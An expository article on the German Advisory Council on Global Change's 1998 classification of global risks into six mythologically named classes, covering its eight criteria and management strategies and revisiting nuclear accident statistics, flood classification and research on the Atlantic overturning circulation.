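# The six mythological risk classes of the German Advisory Council on Global Change

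## The 1998 report, its idea of risk and its criteria

The six mythological risk classes are a scheme for sorting risks by the kind of problem they pose for the people who manage them. The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU, after its German name) published the scheme in its 1998 annual report. The classes take their names from Greek myth: Sword of Damocles, Cyclops, Pythia, Pandora's Box, Cassandra and Medusa. Nuclear power stations are in the Sword of Damocles class, named after the sword that hung by a thread over Damocles' head, because a disaster there would be enormous but is very unlikely. Slow climate change is in the Cassandra class, named after the Trojan seer whose correct warnings nobody took seriously. The Council listed strategies for each class in order of priority, so that an authority short of money or time knows what to try first.

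The WBGU is an independent scientific body that has advised the German federal government since 1992, the year of the Rio Earth Summit. Every year it writes a report on some part of global environmental change, with recommendations for policy and research. In June 1998 it had twelve members, including three economists, a lawyer, a psychologist and a physician, and was chaired by the physicist Hans-Joachim Schellnhuber. Ortwin Renn, a sociologist at a centre for technology assessment in Stuttgart, was also a member. Andreas Klinke, from the same centre, worked on the report as a research associate. Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, write in a footnote that they were "basically responsible" for the classification and the management strategies. The Council credits the name Damocles to a 1990 publication by Renn.

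The federal government passed the report to parliament in April 2000. The printed paper, Bundesregierung (2000), contains the government's reply and, as an annex, the Council's full text. In the reply, the government welcomed the new approach as a help in setting priorities and promised to examine the recommendations one by one, which committed it to very little.

### What the Council wanted from a classification

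Governments faced so many real and suspected dangers that they had trouble deciding which to address first. The Council therefore set out to sort the globally relevant ones into types, identify the gravest, and match each type with strategies that had worked before or looked promising.

In the 1998 report, the Council argues against simply waiting and learning from mistakes, because some mistakes would do damage worldwide. The ancient Greeks cut down their forests, and the soils of Greece are poorer for it to this day, but the damage stayed in Greece. A mistake with the climate, or with a new pandemic on the scale of the Spanish flu, would not be confined to one region. Experiments are not an option either, since nobody will push a reactor slightly past the worst accident its designers can control to check a forecast of the consequences. Scientists have to rely on analogies and computer models,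 and both work badly where causes interact and small changes have large effects.

The Council was just as worried about too much caution. It cited the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's view that taking no risk is the highest risk of all, and it wanted a policy that leaves room for new technology. Its strategies therefore aim to reduce risks to a level that routine management can handle, rather than to zero.

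The Council used two filters to choose risks for the report. First, a risk had to be global, meaning that it was linked to one of the core problems of global change (such as climate change or soil loss), threatened people across borders, or needed worldwide management. Second, the chain from cause to harm had to include an effect on or from the environment. Mad cow disease qualified because people gave cattle the wrong feed, the cattle fell ill, and people who ate the beef then fell ill. Murder and suicide did not qualify, though the Council remarks that they would also fit into its risk classes. The limitation to the environment comes from the Council's mandate and the filters, and the classes themselves do not require it.

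The Council also left out harm that is certain. For example, ships routinely discharge oil residues into the sea. However bad this is, it is not a risk under the Council's definition because it is certain to happen.

### Probability times damage

Engineers and insurers usually express the size of a risk as a product:

R = P × D

P is the probability of occurrence, or how likely the harm is within a stated period. D is the extent of damage, or how much harm would follow if the event happened. If a source of risk can lead to several accidents, one multiplies P by D for each and adds the products. The result is an expected value, the average harm per year over very many years.

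One hypothetical source of risk has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people. A second kills exactly one person every year.

- First source: 0.00001 × 100,000 = 1 death per year
- Second source: 1 × 1 = 1 death per year

The formula rates the two sources as equal. Over a century, the second source kills 100 people. The first has about a 99.9 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 0.1 per cent chance of wiping out a city. The standard deviation of the yearly death toll, which measures how far single years stray from the average, is zero for the second source and about 316 for the first. A country can plan for one death a year, but it has no comparable way to plan for the first source, because almost every generation would see no deaths and one would see a catastrophe.

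The Council illustrates the same point with a source of risk that harms 1,000 people either all at once or steadily over a period. Most people do not regard these as equally bad. The Council thinks this view has some justification, because a sudden loss often takes more resources to repair than the same loss spread over time. It also thinks that modern technology keeps shifting risks towards sudden, large losses. Trains are safer than cars for the individual, but a train crash kills more people than a car crash. Nuclear power and large chemical works go much further in lowering each person's risk while increasing the size of a possible catastrophe. Unlike driving, which each person can decide on alone, a chemical works requires a collective decision.

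The product of probability and harm does not show whether the harm comes in a few large events or many small ones. It is also the same whether the victims are the people who profit from the activity or their great-grandchildren, whether the damage heals in a year or never, and whether the probability comes from fifty years of accident records or from a guess.

### Three areas

The Council kept the formula but limited its use. Its earlier reports had used what it called guard rails, limits beyond which the damage is so great that no benefit could make up for it. A guard rail suits harm that is certain once the limit is passed. Because risks are a matter of chance, the Council widened the limit into a zone. On a diagram with the extent of damage on the horizontal axis and the probability of occurrence on the vertical axis, it marked a normal area near the origin, an intermediate area beyond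 it, and an intolerable area furthest out.

Risks in the *normal area* have a low to medium probability and rather small possible damage. There is little uncertainty about either, and both have narrow statistical ranges. Any harm is local, short-lived and largely reversible. Conflict is unlikely, mainly because there is no marked gap between those who bear the risk and those who benefit from it. The Council's examples are hydroelectric plants and household waste tips. It considers existing law sufficient for such risks and is even open to some deregulation.

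For the *intermediate area* a single departure is enough. Any of these will do:

- high uncertainty about how probable the various amounts of damage are;
- high possible damage;
- a probability close to 1 (of little importance on its own for global risks);
- wide statistical ranges for probability and damage;
- harm that is especially widespread, lasting and irreversible, provided there is a reasoned suspicion that the source causes it;
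- a strong likelihood of protest and conflict, for instance because people see the distribution of risk and benefit as unjust.

Dams and hazardous waste tips fall in this area. The Council compares it to an amber traffic light, which calls for special care. All six risk classes describe types of risk in this area, with the partial exception of Cassandra, which the Council places in the intolerable area.

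A risk is in the *intolerable area* when it is high and brings little benefit, or when the product of probability and damage becomes extreme. The two examples are nuclear winter and a collapse of the ocean's circulation. The rule is a ban or a moratorium, unless society agrees to accept the risk for its opportunities.

These borders are less precise than the diagram suggests, since its axes have no numbers between the end points. Switzerland's accident ordinance, which the Council describes in a box, has a more detailed diagram in its handbook. The vertical axis gives probabilities per plant and year down to 1 in 100 billion, the horizontal axis runs from accident through major accident to catastrophe, and a line separates acceptable from unacceptable risks. The Council drew no such line for global risks. It also gives two accounts of the intolerable area that do not quite agree. The first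 is the set of conditions above. According to the second, in a later chapter of the report, a risk usually falls in this area when several criteria reach extreme values at once. By that account, long-lived pollutants should be banned as a matter of course, because they spread over the globe, last for generations and do irreversible harm. The Council instead gives them their own risk class and a graded set of strategies.

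### Why risk neutrality stops at the first border

A risk-neutral person considers only the expected value and does not care which of the two sources above the country gets. A risk-averse person would pay extra to avoid the first. People differ in their attitude to risk, which raises the question of which attitude a government should take on their behalf.

The Council reviews several rules for deciding under risk. The philosopher Hans Jonas wanted to minimise the greatest harm one can expect. But with some imagination, anyone can think up a catastrophe for any widely used technology, so a society that followed Jonas strictly would be unable to act. John Rawls proposed choosing the option that even those who come off worst could accept, with compensation if necessary. The decision theorist Ward Edwards defended neutrality as a fair compromise, since a society contains both people who seek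 risk and people who avoid it, and the expected value favours neither. Others would combine the best and worst outcomes of each option, or give extra weight to near-certain harm and very improbable catastrophes. The Council concludes that there are good reasons for both neutrality and aversion, and that no argument compels a choice between them.

The report still favors risk neutrality in the normal area, for practical reasons. Estimates there are reliable, so the calculated risk is close to the real one. The calculation counts benefits in the same way as harms, so a government can weigh them against each other and approve useful activities. One can add that the losses are small, reversible and numerous, so a society will actually experience the average as good and bad years offset each other.

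None of that holds beyond the normal area. The estimate may be badly wrong, and an average over many trials means little when the first bad outcome is global and permanent. The Council therefore considers risk aversion quite appropriate in the intermediate area, where limiting the room for very nasty surprises matters more than finding the best balance. It also warns that many risks, each in the normal area, can together reach the intermediate one, so neutrality about each does not guarantee a tolerable total.

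### Few classes, many criteria

An instruction to "take special care" gives little guidance on risks outside the normal area. The Council decided to sort risks into groups and treat each group alike, following the model of toxicologists, who already do this with substances. It rejected a single rule for all risks as too crude, because the risks have so little in common and countries differ so much in wealth and values. It also rejected a separate strategy for every activity, because that would be more than any policy could handle.

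To sort, one needs characteristics to sort by. The Council chose eight.

*Probability of occurrence* runs from 0 to just under 1. An event with a probability of exactly 1, such as the tide, is certain and therefore no longer a risk. A probability cannot be used to predict a single case, so something that happens once in 1,000 years on average may happen tomorrow. Sometimes the uncertainty is more about whom the harm will strike than when. For example, of two people who smoke ten cigarettes a day, one may get lung cancer and the other not.

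*Extent of damage* runs from 0 towards infinity, since a worse course of events is always imaginable. In practice, people can still tell that an exploding store of chlorine gas could do more harm than a car crash. A single axis for damage is a simplification, because damage may consist of deaths, lost income, a ruined ecosystem or a lost monument, and the Council admits that it sees no satisfactory way to turn these into a single figure that all groups in society would accept.

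*Certainty of assessment* is the reliability of the two figures just described. It needs a longer explanation, which follows below.

*Ubiquity* is how far the harm spreads. The Council rates it on a four-step scale of local, regional, cross-border and global. For example, the pesticide DDT and similar substances turn up in the breast milk of women in the Arctic, where nobody ever used them.

*Persistency* is how long the harm lasts. The Council rates it as low for under one year, rather low for 1 to 15 years, rather high for 15 to 30 years, and high for more than 30 years, which it describes as several generations. Nuclear reactor waste, which has to be kept away from groundwater for thousands of years, far exceeds the 30-year threshold.

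*Irreversibility* is the impossibility of restoring the earlier state. The Council means a state of the same type, so a forest that can be replanted counts as restorable even though the original trees are gone. Irreversibility and persistence often occur together, but they are different. Radioactive waste, for example, is persistent but at least in principle not irreversible, because with a great deal of energy one could convert it into isotopes that decay quickly.

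*Delay effect* is a long time between the triggering event and the damage. The delay may be biological, as with many cancers that appear long after exposure, or it may come from a long causal chain in which emissions warm the climate, the warming changes the ocean, and the Gulf Stream eventually fails.

*Mobilisation potential* is how strongly people react to a risk because it offends their interests and values. The Council counts open protest, loss of trust in the authorities, sabotage and psychosomatic illness as such reactions. The Council's best example is the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation that Shell planned to sink in the sea. The prospect of a few thousand litres of oil in the water led to a boycott of the company, while ships were pumping about ten million tonnes of oil a year into the oceans without a comparable outcry.

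Everything that follows depends on these scales, but only the one for persistency has figures. The steps for probability are verbal, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The steps for extent of damage and delay effect need explaining, although the Council calls them self-explanatory. For example, a ten-year delay is long for a medicine but short for an ice sheet. Two careful assessors could therefore rate the same risk differently without either making a mistake.

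### Certainty of assessment

Most risk analysis includes uncertainty, usually as a margin of error. The Council made it a separate criterion. It is probably the most important of the eight for the classification, since three of the six classes depend on it.

The Council explains certainty of assessment with an urn of black and white balls. If somebody has counted the balls and knows that 5 in 100 are black, the chance of drawing a black one is exactly 5 per cent. The result of the next draw is still uncertain, but the odds are fully known. If nobody has counted, one has to infer the mixture from a few draws or ask experts who have glanced into the urn. Suppose that 20 draws, with each ball put back afterwards, have produced one black ball. The best estimate is again 5 per cent, but any share from about 0.1 to 25 per cent is compatible with the draws (a 95 per cent confidence interval). On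 the Council's scale, the counted urn has a certainty of assessment of 1, and a wild guess would be near 0.

Low certainty matters to a regulator because the upper end of the range of estimates then dominates the expected harm, and analysts know least about that end. For example, a source with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of killing 100,000 people has an expected toll of 1 death a year. If that chance is the middle one of three equally plausible figures, the others being ten times lower and ten times higher, the average is 3.7 in 100,000 and the expected toll rises to 3.7 deaths a year. The highest figure accounts for nine tenths of that toll. The Council's practical advice follows the same logic. Limit values and technical standards are usually sufficient when certainty is high, but precaution is due when it is low, in case the upper end of the range turns out to be right.

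Certainty also needs separate ratings for probability and damage, as insurance shows. An insurer can accept a poorly known probability as long as the largest possible claim is clear. If the size of the claim is also uncertain, the insurer can hardly set a premium that covers the costs, so the Council suggests private or public compensation funds instead. This distinction separates the Cyclops class, named after the one-eyed giant, in which only the damage is well known, from the Pythia class, named after the oracle with obscure sayings, in which both damage and probability are uncertain.

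The Council sometimes leans too far towards the view that no event can prove a risk estimate wrong. It writes that standard analyses expect one worst-case reactor accident in 100,000 years on average, and that two such accidents within the next ten years would by no means show the figure to be false. This is logically correct but a poor guide to judgement. If the figure applies to each reactor, and some 430 were running worldwide in the late 1990s, the expected number of accidents in ten years is 0.043 and the chance of two or more is below 1 in 1,000. Two accidents would therefore be excellent grounds to distrust the analysis and to revise its certainty of assessment, which is itself an estimate. The Council comes close to conceding this a page later, when it says that results which repeatedly fall outside an analyst's stated range point to a faulty analysis.

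In their English paper the following year, Klinke and Renn replaced this criterion with "incertitude", a term for whatever probabilities do not capture. They divided it into parts, including ignorance.

### Who chooses the criteria and who measures them

The eight criteria draw on psychological research into how people judge risks rather than on engineering. Psychologists had found since the 1970s that the public considers far more than deaths per year. People ask whether they can control the danger, whether they took it on voluntarily, whether they are used to it, and whether the same people get the benefit and the harm. The Council holds that these concerns have proved useful in everyday life and are legitimate elements of a rational evaluation, whereas technical experts commonly treated them as errors.

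In the Council's approach, public concerns determine which characteristics count, but scientists, not opinion polls, determine how a given risk scores on each. For example, people's concern about lasting harm is a good reason to have a criterion of persistency, but chemists have to measure how long a pesticide remains in the soil. The Council illustrates the limits of perception with passive smoking, which remains unacceptable as a cause of serious illness even if most people think nothing of it. Legitimate political bodies or the people affected decide how much weight each criterion gets, using information that science can supply.

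This arrangement is sensible, though it fits some criteria better than others. Experts can measure ubiquity without asking anyone. But mobilisation potential consists of what people feel and do, so public concern is both the reason for including the criterion and what experts measure when they apply it.

The Council did not adopt every concern as it stood. In the 1998 report it explains what became of each:

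- Control went partly into ubiquity and persistency, because harm that spreads and lasts is hard to contain, and partly into mobilisation potential.
- Voluntariness makes little sense for risks that some people impose on others. The anger about the imposition counts under mobilisation.
- Familiarity is no merit in itself, as people have grown used to deaths on the road. Behind the preference for familiar risks the Council saw a sound instinct, though, which is that nobody knows new ones well yet, and certainty of assessment covers that.
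- Fairness had no criterion of its own. The Council saw no generally valid yardstick for justice and used two stand-ins. High ubiquity was a hint of injustice between people alive today, high persistency a hint of injustice towards later generations.

The last item is the weakest. Suppose a waste tip sits next to a poor district but serves a rich one across the river. Its effects may be purely local, and closing it may end the harm within months, so it would score low on both stand-ins even though the arrangement is plainly unfair. The Council knew that only a study of the individual case could settle such questions, but a checklist that omits the problem is unlikely to prompt that study.

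Klinke and Renn revised the criteria in a 2002 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They added a ninth criterion, violation of equity, to cover the mismatch between those who enjoy the benefits of an activity and those who bear its risks. They also split mobilisation potential, which had been the only criterion aimed directly at public concern and was too broad, into four elements: injustice in the distribution of risks and benefits; psychological stress and discomfort; the potential for social conflict, including pressure on regulators; and spill-over effects, as when a loss of great symbolic weight shakes financial markets or destroys an institution's credibility. The split is useful because a risk can cause much distress and no protest, or the reverse, and a single score would hide the difference. However, injustice now appears twice, as a criterion and as an element of mobilisation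 potential. One can read the criterion as the actual distribution and the element as people's resentment of it, but an assessor who does not separate them will count the same grievance twice.

### From eight criteria to six classes

If each of eight criteria can be either normal or extreme, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, far too many for a scheme meant to be manageable. Klinke and Renn argue that most are dispensable because some criteria are correlated and many of the possible combinations have few or no real examples. The Council, in the text that Bundesregierung reprints, also decided that one extreme value is enough to make a risk a special case, and considered the extremes one at a time.

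The Council excluded risks that combine a very high probability with great harm, because nobody would knowingly permit them. A risk with a very low probability is harmless unless the damage is vast, and that combination defines the Sword of Damocles. Cyclops covers risks with an unknown probability and known damage, while Pythia covers those with unknown damage. Global reach did not distinguish the classes, since all the risks in the report were global. Pandora's Box covers lasting and irreversible harm. Cassandra covers delayed harm and is an exception to the initial exclusion, because people do tolerate probable and serious harm if it lies far enough in the future. Medusa is defined by public mobilisation.

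The Council formed the classes by judgement, not by a statistical procedure that grouped a sample of risks by similarity, and another panel with the same criteria might have arrived at five classes or eight. The Council chose the names with some care, and each points to the one feature that makes its class hard to manage.

The overview in the 1998 report includes ratings for certainty of assessment, which later summaries tend to leave out. The omission matters little for Cyclops, Pythia and Pandora's Box, because where a probability is uncertain, certainty about it is by definition close to nil. It matters more for the other three classes. Only Damocles has high certainty throughout, and the case for calling a nuclear accident very improbable depends entirely on that rating. The Council writes that the probability of a Cassandra risk is known, but its table rates certainty about it as rather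 low. Medusa covers dangers that experts think the public overrates. The experts are fairly certain that the damage from these would be limited, but their certainty about the low probability is again only "rather low".

| Risk class | Probability of occurrence | Certainty about probability | Extent of damage | Certainty about damage | Further criterion | The Council's examples in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
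| Sword of Damocles | low (towards 0) | high | high (towards infinity) | high | – | nuclear energy; large chemical plants; dams; meteorite impacts |
| Cyclops | uncertain | uncertain | high | rather high | – | floods; earthquakes; volcanic eruptions; AIDS; mass spread of species under human influence; early-warning systems for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; collapse of the ocean's heat- and salt-driven circulation |
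| Pythia | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain (potentially high) | uncertain | – | self-reinforcing greenhouse effect; release of transgenic plants; mad cow disease and its human form; certain uses of genetic engineering; instability of the West Antarctic ice sheet |
| Pandora's Box | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain (conjecture only) | uncertain | persistency high (several generations) | persistent organic pollutants; substances that act on the hormone system |
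| Cassandra | rather high | rather low | rather high | rather high | delay effect high | gradual human-made climate change; destabilisation of ecosystems on land |
| Medusa | rather low | rather low | rather low (exposure high) | rather high | mobilisation potential high | electromagnetic fields |

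## Sword of Damocles and Cyclops: great harm with a low or unknown probability

The Sword of Damocles and Cyclops classes both cover possible disasters whose size is fairly clear. Experts can reliably estimate that a Sword of Damocles disaster is unlikely, but they have no reliable estimate of the probability of a Cyclops disaster.

### Sword of Damocles

A king invited Damocles to a banquet and seated him under a sharp sword that hung by a thin thread. The thread held, but it could have snapped at any moment. The banquet also fits the class, because Damocles faced the danger while enjoying a feast, much as a society enjoys the electricity from a reactor.

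Sword of Damocles risks have a probability close to 0 and an extent of damage that tends towards infinity, with high certainty about both. The Council's examples in Bundesregierung are mostly large technical installations. A 1,200-megawatt nuclear power station contains enough radioactive material to harm the health of several million people and make whole regions uninhabitable if all of it escaped, although a complete release is practically impossible for physical reasons. Chemical works have already had disasters of this type. The Council counts more than 2,500 dead and 150,000 injured from the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. Large dams are also in this class, because a breach is very rare but can flood a valley.

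Meteorites are the natural example. Craters on the Moon record 3.3 billion years of impacts, so astronomers can work out how often bodies of each size arrive. One at least 1.5 kilometres in diameter, large enough to affect the whole world, strikes the Earth about once in 300,000 years. Few technologies have accident statistics that good. The damage is less certain than the class profile suggests, though, because it depends on where the body lands. Public mobilisation is not part of the definition, since the class includes both meteorites, which provoke almost no protest, and nuclear power, which provokes a great deal.

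The Council ranked three strategies for the class:

1. *Reduce the disaster potential.* The main instruments are research into substitutes, technical changes that shrink the largest possible accident, strict liability rules, subsidies for alternatives with the same benefit, and an international inspectorate for technical safety.
2. *Increase resilience*, meaning the ability of a system to withstand surprises. This calls for competent licensing and supervision, trained staff, duplicate safety systems of different design, and buffers that leave room for mistakes.
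3. *Prepare for emergencies.* Countries need emergency plans, trained local helpers, protective equipment and international teams, for instance for radiation protection.

Emergency planning comes last because it only limits harm that has already begun. The Council still thought it mattered, and normally expected a government to use more than one strategy.

### Why damage comes before probability

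The order of the list implies a criticism of reactor policy. For decades, engineers had mainly tried to make a core melt less likely, in which the fuel overheats and melts and radioactive material may escape. The Council thought this had done too little to move nuclear power out of the intermediate area, which calls for special care. It considered it more sensible to change the design so that even the worst accident stayed small, and noted that developers had since begun to do so.

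A single extreme value is enough to keep a risk in the intermediate area. For a reactor, the extreme value is the damage an accident could cause. If the probability of an accident is already close to 0, adding another safety pump lowers it further but doesn't reduce the potential damage, so the risk stays in the intermediate area.

The hypothetical source from the previous section, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of killing 100,000 people, shows the difference. Cutting either the probability or the damage to a tenth lowers the expected toll from 1 death a year to 0.1. But cutting the probability leaves the worst case at 100,000 deaths and lowers the standard deviation of the yearly toll from 316 to 100, while cutting the damage lowers the worst case to 10,000 deaths and the standard deviation to 32.

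A very low probability of catastrophe protects people only if the analysis behind it is right and everybody follows the procedures it assumes, whereas a smaller stock of dangerous material protects them even when every safeguard fails. The Council saw the dispute over nuclear power as mainly about whether a society should rely on technology to keep the probability of a catastrophe near zero or choose technology that cannot cause one.

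The Council proposed reactors with a lower energy density, less fuel in each unit, small separate modules and safety features that rely on physical laws. Electricity would cost more, but the Council thought that ruling out a catastrophe would normally justify the expense. If the disaster potential cannot be reduced at a bearable cost, the Council would license the source of risk only if its benefit is vital and the operator does everything possible to prevent an accident and limit its effects.

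The Council declined to say whether a country should use nuclear power at all. It doubted that any alternative offered equal benefits, since reactors emit no greenhouse gases and could supply most of the world's electricity for at least 600 years with reprocessing and breeder reactors. There is much less reason for that doubt now that wind and solar power are cheap, although neither supplies electricity on demand without storage or backup.

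### Nuclear power after Fukushima

The Council called nuclear power a prime example of the Sword of Damocles class. It based this on probabilistic safety analysis, in which engineers list the failures that could start an accident, such as a broken coolant pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. They multiply each frequency by the chance that the safety systems meant to stop the accident also fail. They then add the results for all accident sequences to get the core-melt frequency per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

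The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated about 1 in 20,000. The German risk study of 1989 calculated about 1 in 34,000 for the reactor Biblis B, and about 1 in 280,000 when it included emergency measures by the crew. In 1988, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed a less ambitious target of at most 1 in 10,000 for existing plants.

The world's power reactors have operated for some 20,000 reactor-years. Excluding smaller accidents in which some fuel melted, they have had three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactor cores melted after one tsunami. The table gives the number of accidents expected if each calculated frequency held for every reactor in the world, and the chance of three or more.

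| Core-melt frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (target for existing plants) | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 (US study, 1975) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 34,000 (Biblis B, without emergency measures) | 0.6 | 2% |
| 1 in 280,000 (Biblis B, with emergency measures) | 0.07 | 0.006% |

The record is compatible with the target and barely compatible with the American study, but not with a world fleet as safe as the German study calculated Biblis B to be. The German study covered only that plant, so the record does not refute it, but is evidence against applying such figures to nuclear power in general.

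Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is a rate of about 1 in 7,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 4,000 if one counts the five melted reactors separately. At the lower rate, the risk of an accident at a single plant is low for somebody living nearby, at less than 1 per cent over forty years of operation. But the Council was assessing global risks, and with about 430 reactors worldwide, the same rate means an accident every 16 years on average.

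The probability of an accident at a single plant was therefore "low", but calling it "well known" was much harder to justify. Three events are too few to estimate a frequency precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300. The calculations do not resolve this uncertainty, because they include only the failures that somebody thought to list and rated correctly. At Fukushima, a wave of about 14 metres overran defences designed for less than 6 and disabled the emergency power of several reactors at once. The Council had cited duplicate safety systems as a reason for confidence, but they help little when one cause disables them all. The operator's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, and the management asked for further study.

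Defenders of nuclear power can fairly reply that the record combines very different reactors. No Western regulator would have licensed the Chernobyl reactor, and a higher sea wall would probably have saved Fukushima. Newer plants may well be much safer. But the case for excluding each accident rests on a weakness that analysts took seriously enough only afterwards. The Council thought reactors in countries with poor institutions must be judged differently, though few people in 1998 would have counted Japan among those countries.

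The Council's damage estimate has held up better. Its figure of several million was an upper limit, and no accident has come near it. The containment building at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all the radioactive material, which shows that a core melt need not be a catastrophe. The accident at Fukushima nevertheless forced more than 150,000 people from their homes.

Nuclear power therefore fits the Damocles profile less well than it seemed to in 1998, since the probability of an accident is known with moderate certainty at best. The case for the ranking of the strategies is stronger, however, because a smaller disaster potential would have helped at Fukushima whatever the true core-melt frequency was.

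### Cyclops

The Cyclopes of Greek myth were giants with only one eye, so they could see just one side of reality. In this risk class, the visible side is the extent of damage, which is high and rather well known, and the hidden side is the probability that the damage will occur.

Klinke and Renn first explain the Cyclops image as if either the probability or the harm could be unknown, but then define the class by an unknown probability alone. The Council has no separate class for risks with a known probability and unknown harm. It puts them in the Pythia class because, it argues, nobody can give an exact probability for a harm whose extent is unknown.

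A probability may be unknown because the records are too short to reveal a pattern, as with many volcanoes, because the causes are poorly understood, or because people are changing how often a natural process occurs. The Council also places some chemicals in the Cyclops class because their greatest possible harm is clear but experts still disagree about how the harm depends on the dose. It warns that people tend to underestimate Cyclops risks and protest little against them.

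The strategies, again in order, are:

1. *Find the probability.* Governments should pay for research and set up national risk centres that share their observations. An international panel would connect the centres and evaluate what they find.
2. *Guard against surprises.* The main instrument is strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it even without being at fault. Compulsory insurance can back this up, for instance for settlements on a flood plain. Supervision, training and technical safeguards complete the list.
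3. *Prepare for emergencies and limit the damage*, with largely the same instruments as for Damocles.

WBGU's *World in Transition*, the English edition of the report, prominently recommends both the panel, which it calls the United Nations Risk Assessment Panel, and a worldwide alignment of liability law.

For Cyclops risks, the first priority is to estimate the probability, because a government that does not know whether to expect a disaster every ten years or every ten thousand can hardly decide how much protection is worth buying. In the meantime, liability helps by giving whoever would have to pay for the damage a reason to investigate the risk. Insurers have a reason too, because they must set a premium.

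The first strategy can work, as it did for El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that brings floods to some regions and drought to others. The El Niño of 1982 and 1983 killed about 2,000 people and prompted a ten-year research programme. Scientists then correctly forecast the next very strong one, in 1997. The Council thought ordinary risk management was enough with several months' warning.

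### When the probability depends on people

The Council put nuclear power stations under Damocles but nuclear weapons and their early warning systems under Cyclops, because the probability of an accidental launch depends on maintenance, discipline and politics, and can change continually. The physics is similar in both cases, and experts can estimate the damage about equally well.

An early-warning system detects approaching missiles so that a government can respond before they land. A false alarm can lead people to launch missiles in response. The Council relied on Harald Müller and Karl Frank's 1997 study of the Russian system. Russia had lost parts of the network when the Soviet Union broke up. Several satellites were out of use for lack of maintenance, and power shortages kept causing other satellites and data centres to fail. Most of the deployed weapons were still on high alert, including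 missiles on submarines that never left port. The Council concluded that the danger came from the decay of the Russian forces rather than their strength.

Research can narrow down the frequency of earthquakes because their causes change very slowly, so old records remain relevant. But a budget cut, a new commander or a crisis between two governments can change the chance of a mistaken launch within weeks, and records from calmer years then no longer apply. People also react to estimates. A government that learns its system is unreliable may repair it, or may decide to launch sooner in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons.

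The historical record is little help in estimating the probability of an accidental nuclear launch. Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake in roughly 65 years of early warning, but even if the probability had been constant throughout, that would only show that it was probably below 4.5 per cent a year. The record is therefore consistent with both a risk of 4 per cent a year, which would be appalling, and one of 0.001 per cent, which might be tolerable.

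The Council's ranking puts finding the probability first for every Cyclops risk, which is awkward for this one because the search has no natural end. The Council itself suggested taking the Russian weapons off high alert, which would reduce the probability without anyone having to measure it. Where people are the main source of uncertainty, such measures should come before further research.

The same reasoning makes the boundary with Damocles less clear, because poor maintenance and ignored warnings also affect reactors, and were part of what happened at Fukushima. The difference is one of degree, since regulators inspect power stations, operators publish their incidents and hundreds of reactors add to operating experience every year, while governments keep the state of their warning systems secret.

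### Floods on both sides of the border

The Council lists floods under Cyclops in its overview table, but in its chapter on natural disasters it assigns large floods with good data to Damocles and places earthquakes and volcanic eruptions closer to Cyclops. These classifications are consistent because a flood's class depends on what people know about the particular river.

Where measurements go back far enough, hydrologists can calculate a return period, the average interval between floods of a given size. Germany normally builds its flood defences for the hundred-year flood, which has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one such flood is about 26 per cent. If engineers also know what lies behind the dykes, they can calculate the damage, and the flood is a Damocles risk because its probability is low and its damage high. On a river with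 few or contradictory measurements, flooding is a Cyclops risk, because engineers can still map the land that would be under water but cannot calculate how often it would flood.

On the well-measured river, the first task for policy is to reduce the damage a flood could do, for example by keeping houses off the flood plain. On the poorly measured one, it is to install gauges and study the catchment.

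A return period can also become outdated. The Council notes that people had made floods more likely by straightening rivers, cutting off the natural flood plains with dykes, clearing forests and sealing the soil with roads and buildings. Climate change may shift the frequency further. A flood expected once in a hundred years, based on the past century's measurements, may then come every fifty years, and nobody notices until several have come in quick succession. Dykes add to the problem because the people behind them come to believe that no danger remains.

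### The Atlantic circulation

Among the Cyclops examples, the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation could do the most damage after nuclear war. In this circulation, warm surface water flows north and releases its heat. The water, now cold and dense, sinks near Greenland and Labrador and returns south at depth. According to the Council, this circulation makes European winters 5 to 10 °C warmer than those at similar latitudes in North America and Asia. Fresh water from melting ice or heavier rain makes the surface water lighter, and if the surface water becomes too light to sink, the circulation can stop.

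The Council feared that Europe's climate would then approach that of Canada or Siberia within decades. It pointed out that Europe's farmland fed about 300 million people and Canada's about 30 million. It rated the damage as very high, with great certainty, and the probability as unknown. A collapse would be a single event, so there are no statistics for estimating its probability, and comparing several models could not make up for this because the models have systematic weaknesses.

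Yet the Council also used the collapse, like nuclear winter, to illustrate the intolerable area. Nuclear winter also falls in both places, since the weapons that could cause it are under Cyclops. The Council remarks that some climate risks in the Cyclops class lie partly in the intolerable area. This fits its diagram, where a risk with extreme damage and an unknown probability is a vertical line rather than a point, and the upper part of that line runs through the intolerable area.

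The two positions still lead to different advice. If a risk is classed as Cyclops, the first step is to research its probability, whereas if it is classed as intolerable, the advice is to ban it. A ban is not possible when the risk is that an ocean current will stop, but governments can limit the emissions that might cause this.

Research since then has produced a great deal of knowledge and no agreed probability. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Recent estimates point in different directions:

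- Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic Overturning Circulation Even Under Climate Extremes*, examined 34 climate models under extreme greenhouse gas levels and large inflows of fresh water. The circulation weakened but did not stop entirely in any of them, because winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water to the surface.
- Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdown of Northern Atlantic Overturning After 2100*, looked further ahead. The northern circulation eventually shut down in 70 per cent of the model runs with high emissions, 37 per cent of those with intermediate emissions and 25 per cent of those with low emissions. Most of the shutdowns came after 2100.
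- Valentin Portmann and colleagues (2026), in *Observational Constraints Project a ~50% AMOC Weakening by the End of This Century*, used measurements of the real ocean to correct the models. They expect the circulation to lose about half its strength by 2100, considerably more than the average of the uncorrected models.

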